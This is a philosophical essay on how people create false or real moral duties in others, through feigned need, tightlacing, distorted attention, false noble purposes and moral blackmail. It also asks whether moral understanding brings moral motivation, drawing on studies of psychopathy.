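The chain is a way of locating where a false duty comes from, not a theory of how people think. Few people reason this tidily, and many feel the conclusion first and find the principle afterwards. The first three links work like the premises of an argument, so the conclusion may fail if any of them is false. His view of himself is one of them because most people think nobody owes more than they can reasonably manage. Attention works differently because it determines which facts and principles he considers. Even if everything he believed were true, he would still go wrong if he never thought about his own children.

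A manipulator has good reason to leave the target's moral principles alone. Changing someone's values is slow, and they may notice and resist. A firm principle also helps motivate the act the manipulator wants. Once Iago has convinced Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful, Othello's own sense of justice leads him to kill her. But the principle has to support that act when combined with the false belief. If Othello had believed that nobody may kill a wife for adultery, he would have been much less useful to Iago, even after seeing Cassio with the handkerchief.

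### False facts: feigned need and feigned virtue

The simplest way to create a false duty is to pretend to need help. *Signaling Virtuous Victimhood as Indicators of Dark Triad Personalities* (Ok, Qian and colleagues, 2020) asked 300 American adults and 1,509 Canadians whether they had ever pretended to be hurt or harmed to improve their chances of getting something. About a third of the Americans and a quarter of the Canadians said they had, and more than 70% of each group said they knew someone else who had.

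The researchers suspected that claiming to be a victim works best when the claimant also seems good, because signs of virtue make a stranger's story more credible and the stranger more deserving. They tested this idea, which they call *virtuous victimhood*, in three online experiments. In the first, 235 people read about David, who was paralysed from the waist down by a gunshot, and said how much of a spare $100 they would give him. The average was $23.89 when he was shot while volunteering at a charity softball game, $23.38 when he was walking past a grocery store, and $9.46 when he was visiting a strip club that he went to often. Compared with the neutral grocery store story, the charity work barely raised the amount, while the strip club visit reduced it by more than half.

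In the second experiment, 377 people read a crowdfunding appeal from Jessie, who wanted $6,000 to finish training as a hairstylist. Some versions described her hard life, some her volunteering, some both, and some neither. People rated their willingness to help on a seven-point scale. The average was 2.45 for neither, 3.65 for volunteering alone, 3.97 for hardship alone, and 4.39 for both. The difference between the last two was too small to rule out chance. The third experiment gave clearer evidence that people are more willing to help someone who has suffered if that person also seems moral. It asked 236 people to think of someone they knew who claimed to have had a hard life. They were more willing to help a person they considered highly moral than one whose morals the instructions didn't mention, and much less willing to help one they considered immoral.

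In both experiments that included a disreputable victim, seeming bad reduced people's willingness to help far more than seeming good increased it. A fraudster may therefore need to do little more than avoid looking bad. However, participants only said what they would do, and none gave any money. They also had no reason to doubt the stories, so they were not making a mistake by responding as decent people would, although a liar could easily supply the same kind of information.

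Ok and colleagues also studied who sends such signals. They asked 594 adults how often they told others about their disadvantages and how much they displayed their good character in public. They compared the answers with scores for the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. People with higher scores reported more signalling, and Machiavellianism was the best predictor. The three traits together explained a further 6% of the variation in signalling after the researchers allowed for factors such as sex, ethnicity, income and disability. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to virtuous victim signaling and exploitation of accusations* describes a British study of 750 people with similar results for Machiavellianism and narcissism.

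This doesn't show that the signallers were lying. The questionnaire counted people who told others that they felt financially insecure or struggled with their mental health, and many of them must have been telling the truth. PsyPost's *New study suggests people with dark personalities weaponize victimhood to gain advantage* (2021) reports that the researchers "strongly caution against" assuming that everyone who signals virtuous victimhood has such a personality. Someone who doubted every claim of need would save some money but would wrong many honest people.

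### A false view of oneself

Sometimes people believe in duties they do not have because they are mistaken about themselves, even though the principle and the other facts they rely on are sound. Edlich and Archer's *Tightlacing and Abusive Normative Address* describes a kind of psychological abuse that causes such mistakes. It is called *tightlacing*, after the practice of wearing a corset so tight that it reshapes the body. To tightlace someone is to give them a mistaken view of themselves that makes excessive demands on them seem reasonable. The tightlacer must intend this effect or be able to foresee it.

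Their main example is a ten-year-old boy who isn't normally angry. At dinner he complains about a teacher who criticised him, and puts everyone in a bad mood. Afterwards his father comes to his room and asks why he has to behave like that when his mother comes home late from work with so much on her mind. He tells the boy to keep his ridiculous anger to himself, and walks out.

The boy should consider his mother's feelings, and she may really be tired. But the father wrongly assumes that a ten-year-old can control his anger perfectly and has no need to express it. If that were true, the demand would be fair. Because the father never states this assumption, the boy can't easily dispute it, and if he apologizes, he accepts it. Edlich and Archer compare this to the remark that "even George could win", discussed by the philosopher David Lewis. A listener who argues about whether George will win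 has already let the suggestion that George is no good go unchallenged.

The second example is Francis, a monk who joined his order in his early twenties because he could think of nothing else to do with his life. He takes his vow of celibacy seriously but finds it hard. When he tells his abbot, the abbot replies that for a good priest celibacy is no burden, but the highest form of self-realisation. Francis begins to feel guilty about his sexual thoughts and to chastise himself for them. He may have a duty to keep his vow, but he comes to believe in a false duty to keep it without finding it hard or needing help.

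The moralistic colleague does something similar without saying anything untrue. He points out that your takeaway coffee produces waste, and asks whether child labour went into your shirt and whether your lunch is vegan. Each criticism has some merit. But he constantly presses all of them as if it were easy to meet every one, and a sensitive person may come to believe that it should be. Edlich and Archer admit that this looks less abusive than the other cases. If you are merely annoyed, he hasn't tightlaced you, because their definition requires the victim to accept the false self-image.

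Tightlacing resembles *gaslighting*, which makes people distrust their own memory, perception or judgement. A gaslighting father might tell the boy that the teacher never criticised him. The father in the example questions only the boy's right to be angry, not his account of what happened. Gaslighting leaves its victims feeling incompetent and disoriented, whereas a tightlacer treats the victim as fully competent, and therefore as fully to blame for falling short, so that the victim starts to enforce the demand on himself. Edlich and Archer find the same pattern in post-war Germany, where prominent intellectuals asked Holocaust survivors such as the philosopher Jean Améry to give up their resentment. These intellectuals didn't deny the crimes, but they spoke as if survivors could simply decide to stop resenting them.

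A tightlacer may mean well, and the abbot probably does. On the trickery account he would then be no more a manipulator than the zealous sister. Tightlacing is also awkwardly similar to encouragement. The philosopher Bernard Williams noticed that we sometimes blame people as if they saw a reason they don't yet see, hoping that the blame will help them see it. Teachers and parents do this constantly. Edlich and Archer treat it as a borderline case, which becomes tightlacing only if the person doesn't grow into the demand and the blame continues. A teacher often can't know in advance whether a student will, so a lot depends on what she could have foreseen and on whether she stops when the blame isn't working. Edlich and Archer's account rests on examples and gives no evidence of how common tightlacing is.

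### Distorted attention

True stories can also lead people astray if they draw attention to one person's need and away from everyone else's. Charities raise this worry whenever they put a single child on a poster. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) studied the effect in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter had a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old in Mali. The other gave statistics, such as that 11 million Ethiopians needed food immediately.

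In the first experiment, with 121 people, those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. Psychologists call this the *identifiable-victim effect*. Some participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. After the lesson, those who read about Rokia gave an average of $1.36, and those who read the statistics gave no more than people who had not had the lesson. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's letter cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

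It isn't obvious which donors had their attention in the wrong place. Small and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct amount to give, so the gap doesn't show whether Rokia got too much or the others too little. They also suggest that people might give less overall without identifiable victims. If so, a fundraiser who chooses the photograph could be bringing donors' feelings closer to what mass hunger warrants. She would distort their attention if she left them thinking they owed more to Rokia than to other hungry children. The experimental letter came close to this, because it promised that any donation would go to Rokia, when the money simply went to Save the Children.

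The identifiable victim effect is now in doubt. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, tried to replicate it and found no support. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their estimate as zero. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 0.3% of the variation in responses, whereas identifiability accounted for about 6% in the original experiment. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a related experiment with 2,003 people and found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one.

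These failures are evidence against one well-known technique, but they don't show whether people can distort each other's attention in other ways. The sister could distort her brother's attention by leaving things out. If she talks all evening about their father and never mentions her brother's children, he may forget to ask who will put them to bed.

### A false noble purpose

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked ordinary volunteers to teach another man a list of words and to give him an electric shock for each mistake, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. When volunteers hesitated, the experimenter followed a fixed script, first politely asking them to continue, then telling them the experiment required it, and finally telling them they had no choice. Many volunteers went on to the highest voltage despite the learner's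 protests. The psychologist Jerry Burger later repeated part of the procedure. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports that 70% of his participants went past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version, a difference that could be due to chance.

Milgram thought that people under authority stop feeling responsible and become instruments of someone else's will. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think instead that the volunteers believed they were making a worthwhile contribution to science. In the University of Queensland's *It's not 'following orders', it's 'following a cause'*, Haslam calls them "engaged followers". If he is right, the volunteers' consciences were still working, and they went on because a false noble purpose seemed to justify what they were doing, or even to make it a duty.

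The best evidence for this comes from the prods in Milgram's experiment. If the volunteers were simply obeying, plainer orders should have made them readier to continue, but they became less ready. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the experimenter gave the plainest order only to people who had already resisted the milder prods. *Nothing by mere authority* (Haslam, Reicher and Birney, 2014) therefore reports a new experiment modelled on Milgram's, in which appeals to science motivated participants and orders did not. In later studies summarised by PsyPost (2022), Birney and her colleagues found that people followed instructions more readily when they thought they were advancing a "hard" science such as neuroscience rather than social science. This fits the idea that people continue because they believe they are serving a noble purpose, though they may also trust neuroscientists more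 to know what they are doing.

The rival reading centers on trust. Hollander and Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing trust*, examined interviews that volunteers gave immediately after Milgram's sessions. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, reports that 72% of the 46 interviewees who had gone all the way said at least once that the learner hadn't really been harmed. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions, which gives Milgram some support. Fewer than 25% mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of all 91 interviewees, including those who had refused to go on, used the word "science" or "scientific". About 10% of the obedient volunteers said they were keeping a bargain, because they had accepted money for their time. That is also a moral motive, but accepting the money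 did not oblige them to give electric shocks.

Haslam and Reicher had relied partly on a survey that Milgram mailed to his volunteers weeks or months after the experiment, in which many said they were glad to have helped with important research. By then Milgram's team had told them what the research was for, so the survey is weak evidence of what they were thinking at the time. The interviews took place closer to the event, but a man who has just appeared to torture a stranger, and has to explain himself to the experimenter, has an obvious motive for saying he knew it was safe. Birney and colleagues' *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022) also cites evidence that volunteers were aware of the learner's plight and sensitive to it even as they continued.

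Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, replied that the interviews confirm and extend their account. That seems to overstate the support for their account, since most of the obedient volunteers gave other reasons. But the two readings are compatible. One volunteer told the experimenter, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me". Someone who thinks this way may continue because he values the research and trusts the researcher to keep it safe. On either reading, he could believe throughout that it is wrong to hurt people for nothing. He happened to be right that the learner was safe, but a real torturer could have exploited the same trust.

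### What the manipulator has to know

Deceiving people about the facts requires the least knowledge of them as individuals. A fraud, like the beggar with the false bandage, can fool strangers as long as he doesn't look disreputable. Milgram's experimenter didn't need to know anything about each volunteer's conscience. He had a laboratory, a respected purpose and a script, and he could count on most people to assume that a scientist wouldn't let them kill anyone.

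Directing someone's attention is harder with general knowledge, because that knowledge may be wrong. A fundraiser who had read about Rokia would have learned a rule that later researchers couldn't confirm. The sister doesn't need the rule, because she knows which details her brother hasn't thought about and which he would think about if she gave him time.

Deliberately giving someone a false view of himself takes the most knowledge of him as an individual. To persuade her brother that he can work all day and sit up all night, the sister has to know that he is proud of coping and will take "you've never needed much sleep" as a compliment. But people also tightlace each other without this knowledge, and often because they lack it. The father doesn't know what his son can control, and the abbot doesn't see what kind of man Francis is. If the father and the abbot understood them better, they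 could do the same thing deliberately, but they would also have a reason to stop.

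## Can people be forced to act by making every other choice wrong?

The sister exaggerated what the doctor said and so convinced her brother that he had a duty he didn't have. She could also give him a real one. Suppose their father gets worse and really can't be alone at night, so they hire a night carer. The sister still thinks her brother should do the nights himself. She cancels the carer, tells the neighbour who sometimes fills in not to come, and leaves for a fortnight in Spain. She rings her brother from the airport and tells him exactly what she has done. He tries every agency, but none can send anyone for two weeks, so he packs a bag and drives to his father's house.

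In *Moral Blackmail and the Family*, the philosopher Keller (2016) calls this strategy *moral blackmail*. The blackmailer manipulates someone's circumstances so that it would be morally wrong for them to do anything except what the blackmailer wants. The sister knows her brother could not in good conscience leave their father alone all night, so she removes every acceptable way of avoiding this except his going there himself. She doesn't have to accuse him of anything, or even ask him to go.

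The brother reasons correctly from true beliefs. Children should look after a parent who isn't safe alone, his father isn't safe alone, and he can manage two weeks without serious harm to his own family. He also tried to find a paid carer. He rightly concludes that he must go. His sister only informed him about their father's needs when she told him truthfully about the falls, but she changes what their father needs from him by cancelling the carer.

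Other philosophers use the term differently. *Another Look at Moral Blackmail* (1984) describes a blackmailer who tells someone to do something immoral and threatens to do something at least as bad himself if they refuse. The victim has to predict whether the blackmailer, who is free to relent, will carry out the threat. The brother has no such prediction to make, because his sister has already gone. A related paper, *Moral Coercion*, covers hostage-taking and human shields, which also exploit other people's commitment to morality.

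### How can it be wrong to make someone do the right thing?

Keller admits that moral blackmail can seem paradoxical. The brother ought to go to his father. Someone who gets us to do what we ought to do doesn't usually wrong us, and may even do us a favour, as a friend does by reminding us of a promise. The brother can't complain that his sister stopped him from staying at home, because he agrees that staying at home would be wrong.

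Keller nevertheless thinks that moral blackmail is coherent and familiar. His definition suggests why, because it locates the wrong in how the blackmailer changes the victim's circumstances, not in what the victim does next. Suppose a doctor is on her way to a job interview, and a rival candidate pushes a stranger down the station stairs in front of her, knowing that she will stop to help. She stops, as she ought to, and misses the interview. The rival has wronged the stranger most, but he has also wronged the doctor, and it would be absurd for him to reply that she only did her duty.

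The brother's complaint is similar. Until Friday he had several decent ways of looking after his father, and he and his sister were entitled to choose among them together. She chose alone, and he had to give up two weeks of his time as a result. If he later asked her to cover his lost wages, his having acted rightly would be no reason for her to refuse.

This answers the paradox, but it doesn't tell us which arrangements are wrongful. Keller's definition can't tell us either, because it includes the word "wrongful". Philosophers face the same difficulty with ordinary threats. *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) reserves the word "coercion" for threats that are presumptively wrongful, so it needs a separate way to distinguish them from permissible ones.

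Suppose there had never been a carer, and the sister had spent every night at their father's for two years. Exhausted, she tells her brother that she is going to Spain and that he will have to take over. He again has only one permissible option, and she knows it. But she has only stopped doing more than her share, and few people would call this blackmail. The difference depends on whose responsibility those nights were. Brothers and sisters often disagree about this, so each may sincerely accuse the other of moral blackmail.

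### Families and governments

According to Keller, moral blackmail often operates within families, where it upholds the expectation that women and girls will do most of the caring. *Care Workers on Strike* (Huget 2020) cites a Family Caregiver Alliance estimate that more than 75% of unpaid carers are women, and that women may spend up to 50% more time on care than men do. These figures show that the work is unequally divided, but not how much of the inequality is due to moral blackmail. Some women want to do this work, and others do it because of money, habit or open pressure.

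Moral blackmail could contribute, though. When several relatives could look after a parent, whoever becomes unavailable first leaves the duty to the others. A son who takes a job two hundred miles away, or who keeps forgetting to give his mother her pills, can count on his sister to step in if everyone knows she would never let their mother go without care. He needs to know little about his sister's conscience beyond the fact that she is more conscientious than he is.

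The son may not have planned any of this. Keller's definition of moral blackmail requires a strategy intended to force someone to act, and a son who never thinks about the pills has none. His sister may still have a serious complaint about unfairness. It becomes a complaint about moral blackmail if he forgets on purpose, or notices that forgetting works and keeps doing it.

Keller thinks policy makers also use moral blackmail to make families take on duties of care that the government or society at large would otherwise carry out. A council might close a day centre for people with dementia, knowing that their daughters and sons won't leave them alone all day. Officials can do this without knowing any of the families, because they can generalise fairly safely about how relatives behave.

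The council could reply that it closed the centre to save money and merely foresaw what families would do. We can test this by asking whether its plan would still work if the relatives refused. If the council would then have to pay for emergency care costing more than the centre did, its savings depend on the relatives' consciences. But it could also argue that families owed this care all along and that the centre was a kindness. As with the sister's nights, whether this is blackmail depends on who already owed what.

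### People whose job is to care

A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal or professional obligation to act in someone else's interests. Keller (2018), in *Fiduciary Duties and Moral Blackmail*, argues that carrying out this obligation can create a special moral relationship with that person, bringing moral obligations that may go beyond those of the original role. The beneficiary or an outsider can sometimes control how these obligations develop, and so can leave the fiduciary with only one morally acceptable option.

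Suppose a home carer visits a man with dementia three evenings a week, under a contract that lets her leave with a week's notice. After two years, she is the only person he will allow to wash him, and he is terrified of strangers. She now has a reason to stay that isn't in her contract, and her employer knows this when she asks for a raise. The agency could have rotated several carers so that he got used to all of them, but it may have had good reason to send the same one, since familiar faces are better for him. The rota alone might not show whether the manager wanted to trap her or to do what was best for him.

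Keller uses this vulnerability to explain pressures in certain employment negotiations, the difficulty of separating work from private life, and the injustice that results when women do most of the work in caring professions. Huget's discussion of strikes shows how the pressure works when employees bargain together, though she doesn't use the term "moral blackmail". A strike by car workers mainly affects their employer's profits, but nurses who strike leave patients who depend on them. Huget cites an American estimate that deaths in hospital rise by 19.4% among patients admitted during a nurses' strike, with no better results at hospitals that hire replacements.

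The labour writer Joe Burns argues that the most effective strikes stop production completely. Huget replies that this may be morally unacceptable for many care workers. Nurses usually strike for only a few days, and teachers on strike in West Virginia in 2018 packed lunches for pupils who relied on school meals. She suggests that this restraint may help explain why care workers earn less than other workers with similar skills and experience. This is plausible, but she doesn't test it. Hanrahan and Amsler, in *Who else is gonna do it if we don't?*, describe the West Virginia strike as a response to "care extraction", and any victim of moral blackmail might ask the question in their title.

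The brother has one permissible option and takes it, but Huget thinks care workers deciding whether to strike often fail somebody whatever they do, because even staying at work means accepting conditions that harm the people they care for. She blames the institutions that create this choice. When mental health workers at Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company, went on strike in 2015, patients were waiting longer for treatment than the law allowed because the company employed too few staff.

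Huget also thinks striking is often the right choice overall. If so, employers who accuse strikers of abandoning their patients haven't made every alternative to working wrong. They are trying to make workers feel undeserved guilt about a permissible choice, which isn't moral blackmail. Workers can resist that guilt by thinking clearly about what they owe their patients, but clear thinking won't free them from having to work if striking really would be wrong.

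### When does a duty count as forced?

The brother chose to go to his father for a reason he accepts, so it is hard to see how anyone forced him. In *Moral Blackmail*, Colburn (2025) argues that people are forced to act when they do something because someone else has made all the alternatives morally unacceptable. As Chokvasin (2025) explains in a review of the book, Colburn starts by separating *compulsion* from coercion. Compulsion is force that the victim can't resist, and she isn't accountable for what it makes her do. A woman who gives her wallet to a robber who threatens to kill her does make a decision, but the robber has restricted her choices so that he knows what she will decide. Colburn thinks that making the alternatives immoral can restrict someone's choices in much the same way.

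The sister's blackmail succeeds only if her brother goes because her plan made staying at home wrong. If he had already booked the fortnight off to be with his father, her plan would still have made staying at home wrong, but he wouldn't be going for that reason, so her attempt at blackmail would have failed.

Colburn's comparison with the robber suggests that morality can force people to act, even though, as a sceptic might object, they can always do wrong. The robber's victim could have kept her wallet and died. When we say that he forced her to hand it over, we mean that she had no acceptable alternative. The brother could have stayed at home and watched television, but that wasn't an acceptable alternative either.

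Colburn also has to answer the opposite worry, that if moral demands can force people, every duty will count as moral blackmail. Chokvasin reports the reply that someone who does what morality requires ordinarily sees good reason to do it and does it willingly, whereas a victim of moral blackmail feels deep down that they aren't willing. So a moral demand isn't blackmail merely because it leaves someone no other option.

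To tell whether someone has been blackmailed, it seems more promising to ask how their duty arose than whether they acted willingly. People keep promises unwillingly without anyone having blackmailed them. The brother might stop resenting his sister as soon as he sees his father's face, and look after his father gladly, but his sister would have treated him just as badly. A hiker who comes across a man with a broken leg may also have only one permissible option, but if nobody arranged the accident to make her stop, nobody has blackmailed her.

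An *error theorist*, who is a more radical sceptic, thinks that nothing is right or wrong and that all moral beliefs are mistaken. On this view, the sister can only make her brother's alternatives seem wrong to someone with his beliefs. Her plan would work just as well, so people could still use moral blackmail even if Colburn's definition, taken literally, never applied to anyone.

Colburn then distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. *Explanatory responsibility* concerns a person's part in bringing something about. *Evaluative responsibility* concerns what follows from this, such as whether we should blame them. Suppose the brother misses his daughter's birthday while he is at his father's. His decision to go helps explain his absence, so he has explanatory responsibility for it. But it would be unfair to blame him, and his sister should answer for the disappointment. According to Chokvasin,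 Colburn thinks that some victims of moral blackmail have explanatory responsibility without evaluative responsibility, and that whether they do varies from case to case.

Chokvasin objects that some people willingly accept full responsibility for their choices, even after learning that someone has morally blackmailed them. The brother could apologise to his daughter and refuse to make excuses. This might be admirable, but it wouldn't mean he was to blame, since people often take responsibility for more than their share. Chokvasin also compares moral blackmail to relying on experts who leave out some of the options. That is closer to deception, whereas the brother knows all his options and his sister has made sure that only one of them is any good.

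### Later generations and other people's shares

Colburn extends the idea from individuals to whole societies. If people now do too little about climate change and leave the burden to later generations, those generations will have fewer choices and may have to make sacrifices that nobody could otherwise have asked of them. Colburn considers this a form of moral blackmail. Chokvasin doubts that we can meaningfully blame any one generation if the catastrophe is unstoppable. That objection seems weak where earlier people could have reduced the damage and chose not to.

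A bigger difficulty is that people who put off cutting emissions don't usually do it to make their descendants act in a particular way, so they aren't blackmailers on Keller's definition, which requires such a strategy. Colburn's definition can include them if making the alternatives unacceptable is enough. Even then, it matters why the alternatives are unacceptable. A future city that builds a sea wall to keep itself from flooding acts from ordinary necessity. If it gives up its own comforts to pay for a wall around a poorer city that it can't decently abandon, its position is much more like the brother's.

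The same problem arises when some people don't do their share of a common task. Suppose ten countries each owe a tenth of the cost of preventing a famine, and four refuse to pay. If the other six must make up the difference because people would otherwise starve, the four have relied on the consciences of the six to shift their costs onto them. Colburn calls this taking up the slack. But if the six never owed more than their own shares, they can refuse to pay extra without doing wrong, and nobody has blackmailed them. Colburn's argument therefore applies only where people have a duty to make up for others' failures, and philosophers disagree about when they do.

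### Emotional blackmail, coercion and exploitation

In *emotional blackmail*, someone gets their way by making refusal painful, for example by sulking, withdrawing affection or making the other person feel guilty. If the sister said that a loving son would never leave his father with a stranger, her brother might feel terrible about hiring a carer, but he could see that the guilt was undeserved and hire one anyway. Insight doesn't help him against moral blackmail, because even if he works out exactly what his sister has done, his father will still be alone unless he goes. The two can also occur together. A father who says he will stop taking his heart pills unless his daughter moves home is playing on her feelings, but if he means it, he may also be making it wrong for her to stay away.

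Unlike the robber, who makes refusing dangerous for his victim, a moral blackmailer makes it wrong. The sister's plan would therefore fail against someone with no conscience, though he could still fear a robber. She doesn't need to threaten anything, so she isn't coercing her brother in the usual sense. This looks more like rational persuasion, since she tells him the truth and gives him an excellent reason to go. But she created that reason herself and had no right to do so.

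*Exploitation* means taking unfair advantage of someone, often in a situation that the exploiter didn't create. An agency exploits a carer if it finds out that she is attached to a patient and uses this to refuse her a raise. If it had encouraged the attachment to keep her wages down, it would be morally blackmailing her as well. Moral blackmail doesn't have to be profitable, since the sister might have acted from pure spite.

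These differences matter for Noggle's view that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The brother isn't deceived or weak-willed, and his feelings fit the facts, so if his sister manipulates him, Noggle's view is false. Keller's papers treat moral blackmail as manipulation, and most people would probably say she manipulated her brother into going. But Colburn, in an abstract for a talk, lists manipulation separately from moral blackmail, and Noggle could do the same. He could say that she manipulated the situation but not her brother, and wronged him in some other way. The example therefore counts against Noggle's definition without refuting it. It is much stronger evidence against the hope that conscientious people would be safe if they always reasoned well and checked their facts.

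A moral blackmailer also has to understand morality fairly well. A liar only needs to know what the victim will believe, but the sister has to know which options would really be acceptable to a decent and careful person, because her brother will look for one she has missed. For example, if the local hospice has a spare bed for the fortnight, he can go home.

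## Can someone understand morality without being moved by it?

The sister who cancelled the night carer had to work out which options a decent person in her brother's position would accept. We usually expect that kind of insight from good people, so we might hope that nobody can really understand why an act is wrong without becoming less willing to do it. If so, those who understood good people best would be the least inclined to abuse them. The sister would at least hesitate on the way to the airport once she saw clearly what she was doing to her brother.

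### Does moral judgement bring motivation with it?

Whether someone can make moral judgements without being moved by them is an old dispute in *metaethics*, the study of what moral judgements are. *Internalists* hold that anyone who sincerely thinks they ought to do something is necessarily at least somewhat inclined to do it. *Externalists* think the inclination comes from something else, such as a desire to be good or a concern for other people, which someone could lack while making the same judgements as everyone else.

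Internalists can point out that if a man says flying is wrong but books a flight every month, without excuses or unease, we start to doubt that he really thinks it wrong. Externalists have a simpler explanation for the doubt. Nearly everyone wants to do what is right, so he is more likely to be insincere than to lack that desire.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that externalists misdescribe good people. Suppose a woman plans to vote for a libertarian party because she thinks it is right, but a friend convinces her that she ought to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good person, she will now want to vote for them. Smith thinks an externalist can explain this only by saying that she wants to do whatever is right. He objects that good people care directly about honesty, justice and their friends' welfare, and he considers it a kind of fetish to care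 only about doing what is right. An externalist can reply that she may care about these things as well as about doing what is right. A conscientious person can love her father and also want to do right by him, and the second desire will guide her when she isn't sure what he needs.

Even if the internalists are right, their view offers potential victims little protection. The motivation may be weak, so the sister could judge her plan wrong, feel a pang and still board the plane. Smith's version doesn't guarantee even that pang. Smith holds that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, and the sister's irrationality wouldn't protect her brother.

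Internalism is also about what people think they themselves ought to do, while a manipulator mostly needs to know what somebody else ought to do. The job candidate who pushed a stranger down the station stairs only had to judge that the doctor ought to stop and help. His plan didn't require him to reason further and see that he ought to help too, and that he should never have pushed anyone.

### The amoralist and the sensible knave

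The philosopher David Brink, who defended externalism in the 1980s, uses the example of the *amoralist*. An amoralist agrees that it is wrong to cheat his mother, asks why he should care, and cheats her without reluctance. Brink thinks we can imagine such a person without contradiction. If he is right, moral judgements don't necessarily motivate the people who make them.

Smith replies that the amoralist doesn't really make moral judgements. The amoralist uses moral words only in inverted commas, an idea that goes back to the philosopher R. M. Hare. When he says "wrong", he means roughly "what other people call wrong". Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has learned to apply colour words reliably with the help of a machine. The blind person calls all the right things red, but many people would hesitate to say he has fully mastered the word. Brink anticipated the reply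 about inverted commas. His amoralist might think most people are mistaken about what morality demands, in which case he can't merely be reporting their opinions, yet he might still be indifferent to the demands he thinks are real.

Brink seems to have the stronger argument, though internalists can always insist that the dissenting amoralist is confused. Who is right hardly matters for manipulation, because a manipulator needs to understand morality only in the "inverted commas" sense of knowing what other people call right and wrong. Smith's blind man could choose a red coat for a woman who loves red. Similarly, someone who knows only what her brother calls wrong can arrange his options so that he will call all of them wrong except the one she wants him to take.

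The "sensible knave" in David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) sees that everyone benefits when people are honest and keep their promises. He also sees that a single undiscovered fraud may make him rich without damaging society much, so he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". The knave doesn't reject morality, and he would be worse off if other people did, because he depends on their honesty as a manipulator depends on his victims' consciences.

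Hume doubts that argument will persuade a knave whose heart doesn't rebel at the thought of fraud, but he doesn't accuse the knave of misunderstanding anything. He adds that knaves tend to overreach and get caught, and that even the successful ones have given up the enjoyment of a good character for worthless toys. These may be good reasons not to become a knave, but they matter only to someone who already values an honest character or fears exposure. Understanding why fraud is wrong doesn't produce either.

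### Predicting a conscience and understanding a reason

Knowing what a good person will do differs from understanding why it is right. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills explains what such understanding requires. She imagines Eleanor, who learns from a trustworthy friend that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. According to Hills, she would also have to be able to follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases for herself.

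The sister could predict her brother's behaviour without any of this. After watching him for forty years, she could know that he will never leave their father alone at night in the same way she knows that he will never eat mushrooms. Grasping the real reasons would sometimes even mislead her. If he had absorbed the zealot's mistaken belief that a good son keeps no evening for himself, she would predict his behaviour better by knowing he believed this than by asking what sons really owe their fathers.

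A manipulator therefore needs to predict what the victim will do, and moral understanding helps only as a way of predicting. But it may be the best way when the victim thinks well and the situation is new. A chess player who wants to guess a grandmaster's next move does best to look for good moves. Likewise, the sister has never seen her brother choose between a hospice bed and two weeks of night duty, so to predict his choice she has to judge for herself whether the hospice would be an acceptable place for their father. The more reasonable he is, the more her predictions depend on understanding moral reasons well.

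That might revive the hopeful idea if such a grasp of morality required caring about it. But Hills's list contains only intellectual abilities, and it seems a clever person with no interest in being good could have them all. John McDowell tied understanding more closely to character. He argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that a virtuous person sees situations differently, because she notices the importance of facts that other people pass over. If so, someone who doesn't care will miss things, as Iago fails to foresee that his wife will expose him. This makes a cold manipulator likely to make mistakes, but it doesn't follow that he will make enough of them to fail, and philosophers can't settle that by imagining amoralists.

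### What people with psychopathic traits know about right and wrong

*Psychopathy* is a personality marked by shallow emotions, manipulativeness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. Philosophers have often treated psychopaths as real amoralists, and psychologists have tried to find out whether they understand the morality they ignore.

Many early studies of psychopaths tested whether they can tell moral rules from conventions. As *Psychopaths and blame* by Neil Levy (2014) explains, children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that pulling someone's hair would still be wrong. The psychologist James Blair gave a similar task to a small sample of psychopathic offenders, who tended to say that breaking either kind of rule was wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. Some researchers concluded that psychopaths couldn't see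 how hurting people differs from breaking a convention, because they didn't feel for the victims. Another explanation is that the offenders condemned everything because they hoped to make a good impression.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a forced-choice version of the task, which makes it harder to look good by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners told moral wrongs from conventional ones, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

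In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and to 35 men with no convictions. Some dilemmas involved harming a person directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Others involved harm at a distance, such as flipping a switch to send the trolley towards one person instead of five. All three groups accepted the distant harms more readily than the direct ones, and the groups didn't differ significantly. In a separate stress test, only the psychopathic offenders showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol, which fits the usual picture of them as emotionally flat.

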